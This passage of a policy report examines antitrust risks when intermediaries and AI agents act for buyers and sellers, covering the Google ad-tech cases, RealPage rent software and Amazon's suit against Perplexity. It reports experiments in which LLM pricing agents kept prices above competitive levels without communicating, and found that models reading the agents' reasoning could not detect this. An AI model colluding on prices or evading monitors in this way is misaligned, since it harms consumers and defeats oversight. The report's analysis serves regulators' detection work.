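EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals* (2026) reports that Judge Brinkema gave both sides 30 days from September 2 to submit a proposed judgment. The court had apparently not entered one by late October, but it may do so soon.

The New York suits are further along. Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026) reports that Judge Castel will let juries decide claims of $1.7 billion by about 5,000 publishers, about $900 million by USA Today's owner and about $600 million by the Daily Mail's owner. The claims concern harm to publishers from Google's conduct around AdX. Google has asked to pause the trial while it appeals, which the publishers oppose (Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*).

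Advertisers have had less success. In December 2025, the court in *In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* (Castel, 2025) refused to let one small law firm sue over Bernanke on behalf of everyone who had used Google's buying tool. The firm's expert had averaged the advertisers' losses, even though the prices they paid under Bernanke varied widely. About 59 percent of the proposed group had not used the tool while Bernanke was running.

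In the same opinion, Castel let publishers sue together over AdX's fee. Their expert compared the fee with a benchmark and estimated that the fee had harmed 99.88 percent of the publishers. An average is a reasonable way to measure an excessive fee that nearly everyone pays, but it works badly for a scheme that takes money from some transactions and adds it to others.

### An intermediary that controls which bids arrive

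AI agents could hold back bids in the same way. *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* (Liu, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which a single intermediary decides which bids reach a seller. Its examples of where this could happen include the platforms through which AI agents connect to online services.

In one model, a seller offers one item to several bidders, who each know what it is worth to them. An intermediary sells one bidder the exclusive right to decide what the seller sees. The seller and the intermediary each want to make as much money as possible.

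If one party controls all the bids and the seller has to choose its rules first, any auction without an element of chance turns into a fixed price. Suppose a second-price auction has a $50 floor and two bidders value the item at $90 and $80. Normally the winner would pay $80, but whoever controls the bids can submit only one of them, so the seller gets $50. Google's Bernanke program allegedly lowered the website's price in the same way, by leaving out the $8 bid.

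The intermediary then adds its own charge. For a seller's price *p*, its most profitable minimum charge to a bidder is

*φ*⁻¹(*p*) − *p*, where *φ*(*v*) = *v* − (1 − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*).

Here *F*(*v*) is the probability that the bidder values the item at *v* or less, and *f*(*v*) is the corresponding density. Economists call the function *φ* the virtual value, and it comes from Roger Myerson's theory of revenue-maximizing auctions.

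With one buyer whose value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, *φ*(*v*) = 2*v* − 100, so the intermediary charges the buyer (100 − *p*)/2 on top of the seller's price *p*. The seller then earns *p* with probability (100 − *p*)/200, so its best price is $50.

| | No intermediary | With the intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's total price | $50 | $75 |
| Chance of a sale | 50% | 25% |
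| Seller's average revenue | $25.00 | $12.50 |
| Intermediary's average revenue | – | $6.25 |
| Buyer's average gain | $12.50 | about $3.13 |

In the model, the seller loses half its revenue, and the intermediary gets only half of that amount. The rest is lost because fewer sales take place. The intermediary doesn't need to hide anything, since everyone knows the rules.

The seller's losses depend on how the bidders' values are spread. Under a common technical assumption called regularity, Liu and colleagues construct a case in which the seller earns almost nothing and the intermediary takes nearly all the revenue. If very high values are rarer, the seller can post a price that secures a fixed fraction of what it would have earned alone. The guarantee depends on *α*^(1/(1−*α*)), where *α* runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when extreme values are rarer. This expression is 0.25 when *α* is 0.5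 and rises to about 0.37 as *α* approaches 1.

The outcome also depends on who commits to a rule first. When the intermediary has to commit first, the seller can respond, and in some cases the intermediary ends up with very little. When both choose at the same time, both can do far worse than when either one commits first. AdX had the advantage of moving last because it set its fee after seeing the rival's bid. Making a provider of AI agents publish its commission in advance could therefore help sellers even without a cap, but only if the provider can't revise the commission after sellers set their prices.

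The model assumes that buyers can't bypass the intermediary. This is far from true of shopping agents today, so the losses it predicts don't carry over directly. Its prediction that a seller sees fewer bids when the intermediary has power is easier to use, because a regulator can compare the offers that clients authorised with the offers that reached sellers.

### Rankings that exploit an agent's biases

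Most shopping agents choose from ranked lists rather than bid in auctions, and the company that ranks the products can exploit the agent's mistakes. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a market in which a platform and its sellers exploit such mistakes without an agreement. Tacit collusion usually means that competitors keep prices high without talking to each other. Affonso calls this form vertical because a platform and its sellers are at different stages of the same sale.

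The simulated market has one platform, six sellers with products of different quality, and an AI agent that buys for consumers. The agent scores each product on quality and price, then adds points for things that shouldn't matter, such as a high place in the list, a badge or a manipulative description. Affonso based the size of these errors on tests of real models, including the mock-shop experiment by Allouah and colleagues.

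The platform decides how much sellers' payments count in the ranking, which products get badges and whether to show decoys (products that make another one look better). Sellers decide how much to pay and how aggressively to write their descriptions. The platform and the sellers each learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds which choices earn them the most. Affonso ran the market 100 times and measured consumers' gain as the quality of the product they got minus its price.

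| Who learns to exploit the agent | Change in consumers' gain |
|---|---|
| Only the sellers | +9.6% |
| Only the platform | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

When both learn, consumers lose more than twice the 17.4 percent they would lose if the two effects simply added up, because the platform's ranking changes the effect of the sellers' tricks. When the platform ranks by quality, good sellers earn higher margins and can spend more on their descriptions, so persuasive descriptions tend to belong to good products. When payments decide the ranking, a weak seller can buy a place at the top. The worst seller's share of sales rises from 5.5 to 18.6 percent.

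Affonso also fixed the weight of payments in the ranking and let only the sellers learn. The sellers' tricks still left consumers slightly better off when payments counted for two-thirds of the ranking, but 69 percent worse off when payments alone decided it. A regulator shouldn't treat two-thirds as a safe limit, because these figures measure only what the tricks add to the effect of the ranking.

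The percentages depend heavily on how the agent works. The agent is a formula that makes the same errors throughout, while providers can correct a real model once they notice a bias. Without the position bias, manipulated descriptions left consumers about 10 percent better off. The result that good sellers write more persuasive descriptions also depends on those sellers having higher margins. A seller of poor products with a very high margin could outspend them.

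The simulation is good evidence that a regulator shouldn't wait for proof of an agreement. Most of the harm appears when the platform acts alone, so its ranking rule is the best place to start. If one company runs both the marketplace and the agent, it has less reason to fix the agent's position bias, because the bias makes top positions worth more to sellers.

### Check individual transactions

A regulator should ask for the fee on each transaction, because average fees did not reveal dynamic revenue share. It can then sort the transactions by level of competition and compare the fees.

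Suppose a provider of AI agents reports an average commission of 5 percent on 1,000 orders of equal value. The records show 3 percent on 600 orders from shops that also sell through a rival agent, and 8 percent on 400 orders from shops that don't. The average is correct, but shops that don't use a rival agent pay more than twice as much per order.

The difference could have an innocent cause. The second group might sell clothes, which customers often return, while the first sells books. A better comparison follows the same shop over time. If its commission falls from 8 to 3 percent in the month it joins a rival agent, and its products and returns haven't changed, competition is the likely reason.

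A fee that falls when a rival appears is strong evidence that the provider can charge more where sellers have no alternative, though such a fee is not illegal by itself. Access logs can help show whether the commission software also read information that rivals lacked.

### Replay past auctions under the stated rule

A provider usually tells its clients how it picks a winner or sets a price. A regulator can test whether the provider follows its stated rule by applying that rule to past transactions.

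1. The regulator picks a random sample of past auctions and gets the rule that applied on each date.
2. It collects every bid as the client gave it, including bids that never reached the auction.
3. It applies the rule and records who should have won and at what price.
4. It compares this with the actual winner, the actual price and the fee.

The second step is essential. In the Bernanke example, the clients' bids were $10, $8 and $5, so the rule gives a price of $8, and the replay shows a $3 gap from the actual price. If the regulator starts from AdX's records, which contain only $10 and $5, the rule gives $5 and the auction seems correct.

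Some mismatches will have innocent causes. A bid may arrive too late, or an advertiser may run out of budget a moment before the auction. Such mismatches should hurt the provider about as often as they help it, unless something about the system skews them. Suppose a replay of 10,000 auctions finds 400 mismatches, and 300 of them favour the provider. If each were equally likely to go either way, the expected number favouring the provider would be 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The regulator should still check whether something about the system explains the imbalance, such as a time limit that rivals often miss because their connections are slower.

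A replay can only detect departures from the stated rule. The Unified Pricing Rules were public, so replaying auctions run under them would show no departure. To measure the rules' effect, the regulator would have to replay the auctions with the floors that websites had set before 2019. This would give only a rough estimate, because bidders would have bid differently under those floors.

Replaying an AI agent's choice is harder because the agent may choose differently each time it gets the same request, so the regulator has to run each request many times. It also needs the client's instruction, the offers as they looked that day and the version of the model that made the choice. Suppose an agent bought from a shop that had paid for a high position. If it chooses that shop in 60 of 100 replays with the original list, but in 35 of 100 with the list sorted by price, the position probably mattered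 a lot.

Sorting by price may favor poor products by putting them at the top, so the regulator should also replay the request with the products in random order. If the agent's choice hardly changes from one order to another, a seller gains little by paying for position.

### Compare bids, payments and receipts

Clients and sellers can run a third check without access to the provider's software. For each transaction, they compare what the buyer offered, what the buyer paid and what the seller received. The amount paid minus the amount received should equal the fees that the intermediaries disclosed.

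In the first Bernanke auction, the advertiser pays $8 and the website receives $5, a difference of $3. In the later one, the advertiser pays $10 and the website receives $12. Across both auctions, payments total $18 and receipts total $17. The $1 difference looks like a small fee, so testers can detect the manipulation only by examining each auction separately.

Matching the records is difficult because the advertiser and the website each see only one end of the sale and may not know who the other is. Advertisers and websites could pool their records and match them by time, page and size of ad space, but popular pages sell many spaces every second, so these details may not identify a single sale. A shared transaction number would solve this. Matching is easier in shopping because the customer and the shop both have an order number.

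The comparison can miss payments that don't belong to any particular sale, such as a monthly invoice for "marketing services", so the regulator still needs the full list of sellers' payments.

### Who holds the data

| Check | Data needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Fees by transaction | Fee on each sale; whether the seller had other offers | Provider; sellers and rival agents know about the other offers |
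| Replay of an auction | All original bids, floors, and dated versions of the rule | Provider; bidders and sellers have their own parts |
| Replay of an agent's choice | Instruction, offers seen, ranking and model version | Provider; marketplaces may keep old rankings |
| Bids, payments and receipts | Client's limit or bid, amount paid, amount received | Clients, sellers, and card networks for the payment |

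The provider holds most of the evidence needed for these tests, but it may not keep a record of the options its agent rejected. If an agent compares 20 shops and buys shoes from one, a normal purchase record shows the shoes but not the other 19 shops. Shops also change their pages, so nobody can rebuild the list of options a year later.

A regulator therefore has to order the provider to save the data before anyone suspects wrongdoing. A random sample would be enough. If 10 million people each make one request a week, saving one in 1,000 gives 10,000 a week, or about half a million a year. The regulator should choose the sample itself, or have the provider use a random method that the regulator can check, because a provider that picks its own sample could leave out the most incriminating transactions.

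## Judging a provider that acts for competing clients

In the Bernanke example, Google allegedly left out one AdWords client's bid so that a website earned less from another client. It could do this because it bid for both advertisers. Any provider that decides for rivals has the same opportunity, even if the rivals never talk to each other or know that they share a provider.

### One agency with two bidders

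Suppose an independent agency bids for the $10 and $8 advertisers from the Bernanke example, against the same outside bid of $5. If it leaves out the $8 bid, the seller again receives $5 instead of $8 under the second-price rule.

The second advertiser loses nothing, because it would not have won, and it may never find out. The trick works only because the agency represents both the winner and the winner's closest competitor. If it represented the advertisers who value the space at $8 and $5, leaving out the $5 bid would change nothing.

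An agency can also keep its clients from bidding against each other. Two running-shoe companies might each pay to appear when people search for the other's name. Both would save money if both stopped, but neither wants to stop alone, and an agreement between them could break antitrust law. An agency that bids for both can stop both from bidding on the other's name. *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2019) describes this method and a subtler one, in which the agency rotates its clients across postcodes and quarter-hours so that they reach the same audience but never bid in the same auction.

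They consider these practices lawful in the US and the EU because the agency is an independent company that decides for itself how to bid. The main exception is a hub-and-spoke cartel, in which rivals choose the same agency in order to coordinate through it.

### Agency mergers and Google's revenue

Seven networks own most of the large American marketing agencies. Decarolis and Rovigatti combined data on about 6,000 large advertisers and nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions to find out whether prices fall when advertisers share a network.

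Decarolis and Rovigatti used 21 cases between 2014 and 2017 in which a network bought an agency. Each purchase put some rival advertisers under the same network, and the network was unlikely to have bought the agency because of prices in any one small group of keywords. Comparing advertisers before and after they hired an agency would be misleading. Their average price per click fell from about $4 to $3, but some may have hired an agency because they had been bidding badly.

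In the affected markets, concentration rose by an average of 245 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure that runs up to 10,000. The researchers estimate that a rise of this size cut Google's revenue by 11.3 percent. The price per click fell, while the number of searches and keywords did not clearly change. Advertisers also bid less on their rivals' brand names after a merger.

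Some of the 11.3 percent may have causes other than holding back bids. Industry experts told the researchers that pooling clients' data helps agencies improve their ads' quality scores, and Google charges less per click for better ads. The estimate also leaves out Google's response, which included introducing higher minimum prices in 2017 and reducing the number of ads on each results page.

A common agency can also change the bids of advertisers it doesn't represent, as Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020) show in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*. In one example, five advertisers compete for four positions on a search page, and each winner pays the next-highest bid per click. An agency that represents the highest and third-highest bidders cuts the third bid from $2.30 to $1.80. This makes the second position cheaper, so the independent advertiser who holds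 it has less reason to compete for the top position and lowers its own bid from $3.15 to $2.90. The search engine's revenue falls from $96 without the agency to $86 with it, and half of the loss comes from the independent advertiser's reaction.

The agency can choose bids that look exactly like those of independent advertisers who value clicks less. A regulator who sees only the bids would find nothing wrong, so it has to compare them with what the clients told the agency, as in the replay test for auctions.

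### RealPage's rent software

Shared software can weaken competition among sellers too. RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest US provider of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products used private records from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The software collected these records from the programs landlords use to manage leases and payments. It recommended rents using models that predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment and whether current tenants would renew.

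Competition between landlords can lower rents. Suppose two buildings on the same street have 100 apartments each. At $2,000 a month, each building fills 90 and collects $180,000. If one owner cuts the rent to $1,900, that building fills 97 apartments, five of them with tenants from the other building, and collects $184,300. The other building is left with 85 tenants and collects $170,000. An owner who considers only their own building would make the cut. Software set to maximise the two buildings' combined income would not, because the cut reduces that income by $5,700.

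Software can weaken competition between neighbouring property owners even if it never calculates a combined total for them. If its recommendations to each owner reflect the other's actual leases, each has less reason to worry that the other is quietly offering discounts.

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords in January 2025. They alleged that the landlords unlawfully shared private data through RealPage and agreed to align their pricing by using the software as designed. These agreements were the landlords' individual contracts with RealPage, so the government did not need to find a secret pact among the landlords. It also alleged that features called guardrails overrode the models in ways that tended to push rents up, and that landlords discussed pricing at RealPage's user meetings. A separate claim alleged that RealPage monopolised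 the market for rent-setting software because competitors without a similar pool of private data could not keep up.

RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025.

| Subject | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | The software uses only the owner's private data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training models | Landlords' private data must be at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
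| Location | Existing models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state; future models trained on private data can't distinguish areas within the country |
| Software features | RealPage can't impede landlords who reject a recommendation; limits on increases and cuts must be equal |
| Contact between landlords | RealPage can't survey landlords for private data or host discussions of pricing strategy |

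The RealPage settlement lasts seven years but can end after four, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A monitor will check compliance for three years. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, Newsday reported. In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft told landlords that they could continue mostly as before.

The settlement imposes a real restriction by ending the software's access to rivals' current leases. But competing landlords can still use the same software to set their rents, and it can still learn from their old private data. The settlement deals mainly with the data and does much less about one company advising all the rivals.

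The government was stricter with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments for various owners and has its own pricing software. Under a settlement proposed in July 2026, that software can't pool data from different owners, even if they are all Willow Bridge clients (U.S. Department of Justice, *Competitive Impact Statement*, 2026). Willow Bridge must also let the government inspect the code. The settlement is the closest precedent for a provider whose AI agents act for competing businesses.

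### Where the rent cases and state laws stand

No court has yet decided after a trial whether RealPage's software broke the law. In a July 2026 filing, the U.S. Department of Justice treats the RealPage settlement as a judgment the court has entered. A judge approved the settlement with Greystar, a landlord, in March (Fowler 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). Claims against some other landlords were still open in July.

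Renters sued separately in Tennessee, where the court has approved their settlements with RealPage and the landlords (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling companies deny wrongdoing. The District of Columbia, which brought its own case, settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million in September (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

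California and New York both enacted laws on pricing software in October 2025. California's AB 325 covers every industry. It bars companies from using shared pricing software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the software's prices. It also makes cases easier to bring without direct evidence of a conspiracy. New York's law, which covers only rented homes, bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses several owners' data.

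Neither law is limited to software that uses private data, so both could cover software that the RealPage settlement allows. The laws also apply to other companies, while the settlement binds only RealPage.

### Can AI agents keep prices high by themselves?

RealPage's landlords signed contracts that investigators could read, but AI agents may be able to keep prices high without any agreement. In experiments published as *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), researchers from Mila, IBM and Tara Research had two agents set prices for competing firms. The agents ran on a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

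Each product cost $1 to make. Firms that competed fully would charge about $1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge about $1.93. In each round, the agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, then chose a new price. They could not send each other messages. The researchers started the agents near the competitive price, told them to maximise long-run profit and let them play 300 rounds. They repeated the experiment 20 times.

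They measured the result as

Δ = (*π* − *π*ᴺ)/(*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ),

where *π* is the average profit per firm, *π*ᴺ is the profit under full competition and *π*ᴹ is the profit if one owner set both prices. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The agents earned $27.36 per round, compared with $22.30 under competition and $33.75 for a cartel, so Δ was 5.06/11.45, or about 0.44.

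| Instruction to both agents | Average price | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | $1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit but avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| Maximise profit, with the model's internal activity adjusted towards competition | $1.49 | 0.01 |

Telling the agents to avoid collusion raised the average price by about 14 percent. The firms also earned less, so the instruction seems to have made the agents worse at pricing rather than more competitive. The researchers report that a stronger model, GPT-5.4, responded better to such instructions.

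Reading the agents' reasoning did not reveal which ones were colluding. The researchers could move Δ from 0.01 to 0.78 by adjusting the model's internal activity, but another model that read the agents' written reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent every time. Six other models did no better. A regulator should therefore examine the prices agents set and not rely on their explanations.

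The experiment does not show that the agents were cooperating. When the researchers described the same task in algebraic symbols, without words such as "price" or "profit", the agents charged $2.83, far above what a cartel would charge, and earned less than they would have by competing. An agent that charges too much by mistake can therefore look like one that colludes. A better test would force one agent to cut its price, then check whether the other retaliates and whether both later return to the high price.

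The market was also very simple, with two firms that used the same model. The results are therefore weak evidence about markets in which sellers use different agents, but the setup is a fair imitation of two rival shops that hire the same provider. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, whose 2024 design the new experiments follow, found that agents based on GPT-4 also kept prices above the competitive level.

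Firms that keep prices high merely by watching each other usually break no law. The researchers argue that this tolerance made sense only because people find such coordination hard to sustain, and they want companies to test and certify pricing agents before using them. Critics reply that this would hold software to a stricter standard than human managers. There is too little evidence to presume that every pricing agent colludes, but a regulator has good reason to run a provider's agents against each other in a simulated market and measure Δ.

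### When pooled buyers help consumers

A provider that acts for many buyers often benefits them, especially when they face a powerful seller. Google earned 75 to 80 percent of US search advertising revenue from 2016 to 2018, and Decarolis and Rovigatti see advertising agencies as a counterweight to it. They expect some of the advertisers' savings to reach consumers as lower prices, because most advertisers face more competition than Google does, but they leave open how much.

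With shopping agents, the benefit is more direct because the client is the consumer. An agent with 500 orders for the same dishwasher could ask for a bulk discount, apart from any bargaining power it has from its overall size. The 500 households don't compete as sellers, so pooling their orders doesn't raise prices for others the way pooling landlords' decisions does.

Pooling buyers is more troubling when the seller is weak. Suppose someone is selling a used camera online, and three people would pay up to $100, $80 and $50. If they competed, the seller might get just over $80. But if one agent acts for the first two, it can hold back the $80 buyer and offer $51, just enough to outbid the third. Pooling doesn't counteract any market power here, because the seller has none. An agent that recruits for several employers could hold down wages in the same way.

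A minimum price of $75 would protect the seller from the $51 offer, but the camera would go unsold if no buyer would pay more than $70. Decarolis and Rovigatti warn that Google's higher minimum prices may push out small advertisers, including those that don't share an agency with a rival.

### Four questions for a regulator

| Question | RealPage, as the government alleged | Advertising agency network | Agent that pools shoppers' orders |
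|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data does it pool? | Competing landlords' | Advertisers', including rivals' | Shoppers' |
| Who sets the objective? | RealPage, through the software's design | The network | The provider, within each shopper's request |
| Can clients override it? | Yes, but the settlement had to protect this right | They set budgets but may not see how their bids interact | Yes, at checkout |
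| Who gains? | Landlords, at tenants' expense | Advertisers and the network | Shoppers, if the provider passes on the discount |

To test whether a provider uses one client's private data to advise a rival, a regulator can change that data and check whether the rival's advice changes. Suppose the provider's software recommends rents for two competing apartment buildings. The regulator could lower the second building's recorded occupancy from 95 to 85 percent and leave its advertised rents alone. If the recommended rent for the first building changes, the software is using the second owner's private data. This test only covers data the software uses when it makes a recommendation, so the regulator still has to check the model's training data separately.

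The provider should make the same decision for a client whether or not it also acts for the client's rival. A regulator can test this by rerunning the decision as if the rival used another provider. In the auction, a loyal agency would bid $8 for the second advertiser in both cases. If it bids $8 only when the first advertiser is not its client, it is no longer competing on the second advertiser's behalf. The test also catches bids that look normal from outside. A pooled order for dishwashers would fail it too, because the discount depends on the other clients, but in that case the shoppers benefit.

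Clients' right to override the provider means little if refusing a recommendation takes much more effort than accepting it. Default settings can also favor increases over cuts. If a landlord's software automatically accepts increases of up to $100 but cuts of only up to $25, it will apply a recommended $100 increase in full but only $25 of a recommended $100 cut. The regulator should compare how the system treats increases and cuts. A high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of control, because clients also accept good advice.

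**Who keeps the gain?** In the auction, the winning advertiser saves $3 if the agency charges it the actual price. Under Bernanke, Google allegedly still charged the winner $8. Agency networks fall somewhere in between. Their fees come to about 17 percent of what advertisers spend, and Decarolis and Rovigatti see no guarantee that the deals networks negotiate with Google benefit their clients. Leaving the gain with clients is a much weaker defence when the clients are sellers, because landlords who gain from higher rents do so at their tenants' expense.

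A platform that supplies the buying tool has the opposite incentive to an independent agency, because it earns more when prices are higher. Decarolis told the American Economic Association that platforms could preserve their monopoly power by offering such tools directly to advertisers.

Meta could soon face these questions on Facebook Marketplace, where Muse already negotiates for some sellers. If two neighbours both use Muse to sell the same model of keyboard, a buyer who rejects one price may get the next quote from the same agent. No public evidence shows that Muse coordinates such sales. A regulator could check by listing identical keyboards from two test accounts and comparing the lowest price each accepts when both use Muse and when only one does.

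## Checking whether rival agents and tools are shut out

A client who gets bad service from one provider can switch only if another company's tool can do the same job. A provider can protect itself by making rival tools work badly, or not at all, with something its clients need. In advertising, for example, websites needed live bids from AdX, and Google sent them only to websites that used its own ad server, DFP.

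### The tie between AdX and DFP

Suppose a website earns $100,000 a month from ads and pays $2,000 a month for DFP. A rival offers its ad server for free. If switching meant losing AdX's live bids, and that cut the website's income by 10 percent, the website would save $2,000 a month but lose $10,000. The rival would have to pay the website more than $8,000 a month to win its business, even if the two ad servers were equally good.

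The publisher News Corp considered leaving DFP in 2017. A former executive testified that the company expected to lose at least $9 million in advertising revenue that year if it left.

Antitrust lawyers call this arrangement tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another. The government had to prove that AdX and DFP were separate products, that Google made websites take DFP to get AdX, that Google had enough power over exchanges to force this on websites, and that the tie affected a substantial amount of commerce. Judge Brinkema found all four in *United States v. Google LLC*.

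Google combined its ad exchange, AdX, and its ad server, DFP, into one product, Google Ad Manager, in 2018. But courts look at whether customers want two things separately, even if a company sells them together. Some companies sold ad servers without an exchange and others ran exchanges without an ad server, so a website could reasonably want to use AdX with another company's ad server.

The second element was harder, because a website could use AdX without DFP through a feature called AdX Direct. However, AdX Direct did not send a live bid to compare with other offers, so the website had to decide whether to give AdX the space before it knew what AdX would pay. Judge Brinkema did not consider this a real substitute, so the condition existed in practice.

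Support for the third element came from AdX's size, its 20 percent fee, and its access to AdWords advertisers whom websites could hardly reach any other way. The fourth element is rarely in doubt. In *United States v. Loew's* (1962), a case about distributors that sold films to television stations in blocks, the Supreme Court accepted $60,800 as enough.

Google had also closed off a way around the tie. In 2011 it bought Admeld, a company that helped websites sell ad space through several exchanges and could send live bids to ad servers other than DFP. Google then shut that ability down. This shows that the connection was technically possible and that Google chose to remove it.

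Several rivals left the market, including OpenX, which closed its ad server, and Kevel, a smaller company that turned to other kinds of customers. Companies also leave markets because their products are worse, so these exits prove little by themselves. News Corp's estimate is better evidence because it measured the money News Corp would lose without AdX, a loss unrelated to the quality of the other ad server.

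### Google's defences

Google argued that it had no duty to help its rivals, and American law mostly supports that position. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a rival telephone company complained that Verizon was slow to connect rivals to its local network. The Supreme Court rejected the antitrust claim, partly because a company that must share whatever it builds has less reason to build it.

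Judge Brinkema gave several reasons why *Trinko* did not protect Google, according to Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC*. The tie restricted Google's own customers by pushing websites into using DFP, while *Trinko* concerned a simple refusal to deal with competitors. Verizon, the defendant in *Trinko*, also worked in a heavily regulated industry where a regulator already oversaw how it treated rivals, whereas online advertising had no such regulator.

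She also drew on *Aspen Skiing* (1985). There, the owner of three ski mountains stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth after years of offering one, and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the owner of the three mountains. The Admeld shutdown looks similar, because in both cases a company ended an arrangement that already worked.

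Google also argued that a company may design its products as it likes, but Judge Brinkema did not accept that this freedom covered a policy that forced websites to take DFP. Courts have good reason to be careful about restricting product design, because almost any improvement that makes two products work better together disadvantages rivals. But Google could have kept a fast connection between DFP and AdX while also sending live bids to other ad servers.

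Google also said that keeping sales inside its own tools protected people from fraud and unsafe advertisements. The judge found that this did not justify the tie, and Google's other practices make the explanation hard to believe. DV360 bought space through rival exchanges, so Google could evidently manage the risk of dealing with other companies' tools. AdX Direct already placed advertisements on websites that did not use DFP.

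After losing its ad tech antitrust case, Google offered to send AdX's live bids for open-web display ads to every rival ad server. The offer suggests the connection was workable. It doesn't show the connection was cheap or risk-free, because a company facing a break-up will accept costs it would otherwise avoid.

Judge Brinkema assessed Google's conduct as a whole because the practices strengthened each other. The AdWords restriction made AdX's bids valuable, tying AdX to DFP kept websites that wanted those bids on DFP, and DFP's rules then sent more sales to AdX. A regulator examining each practice alone could have found each too small to matter.

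The judge did not hold that Google broke the law by buying DoubleClick, which gave it DFP and an exchange, or Admeld. The purchases helped Google become dominant, but the government had not shown that they were unlawful in themselves. A provider of AI agents may likewise build or buy tools for both shoppers and shops without breaking the law, and a regulator will usually learn more from how the provider uses those tools afterwards.

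### Three ways to shut out an agent

People complain about "blocked agents" in situations that differ a great deal.

| Situation | Example | Who loses | Closest American precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop blocks an outside agent | Amazon and Perplexity's Comet | Shoppers who want to use that agent in that shop | *Trinko* |
| A platform admits only its own agent | WhatsApp and Meta AI | Rival agents that reach people through the platform | *Aspen Skiing* |
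| A provider bars its clients from using other tools | No public case yet | The clients, and the companies that make the other tools | The AdX–DFP tie |

The categories can overlap. Amazon has its own AI shopping assistant, so when it blocks outside agents it is also a platform that admits only its own. A regulator should ask which product the company is protecting, because a shop that just doesn't want bots on its site has a different motive from one that wants to sell its customers an agent.

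### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that, before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies software to a website and would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

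Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court in California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban until the case is decided. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* reports that the court saw strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation.

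On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out Amazon's injunction against Perplexity. The hacking law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court decided that the shopper accesses Amazon's computers and that the assistant is only a tool. It relied on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail.

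1. The shopper asks the assistant to find an item.
2. Comet, which runs on the shopper's own computer, requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers return instructions for navigating the page, and the assistant carries them out in the browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout, while Amazon argued that an agent does far more than display pages. The court did not decide which argument was better.

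The appeals court said that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). It found only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and the district court still has to decide the claims.

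The ruling gives shopping agents limited protection. It concerns hacking laws, so Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service. It also doesn't require Amazon to make its site work with Comet, so Amazon can try to detect and block the assistant by technical means.

It may not protect every agent either. Muse runs on its own secure computer rather than in the shopper's browser. If Meta operates that computer, a company's machine contacts the shop directly, which Perplexity avoided. A court could still say that the shopper is the one who acts, but it would need a further argument.

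The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as legally and technically correct. Its reasoning appeals to anyone who thinks shoppers should be free to choose their own tools. Amazon also has a reasonable point, because a shop that can't tell an agent from a person will struggle to investigate an order that goes wrong.

An antitrust claim against Amazon would be harder to win than the one against Google. Amazon's customers can still shop by hand, so the block doesn't force them to take another Amazon product. The claim would be stronger if Amazon let its own assistant do things it forbids other assistants to do, such as placing orders automatically, and many customers had come to depend on that.

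### Meta's assistant on WhatsApp

WhatsApp has an interface that lets businesses' own systems exchange messages with customers. An airline can use it to send boarding passes, for example. AI companies used it to offer assistants, so people could message ChatGPT the same way they message a friend.

On October 15, 2025, Meta introduced a policy that banned general-purpose AI assistants other than its own Meta AI from this interface. The ban took effect on January 15, 2026.

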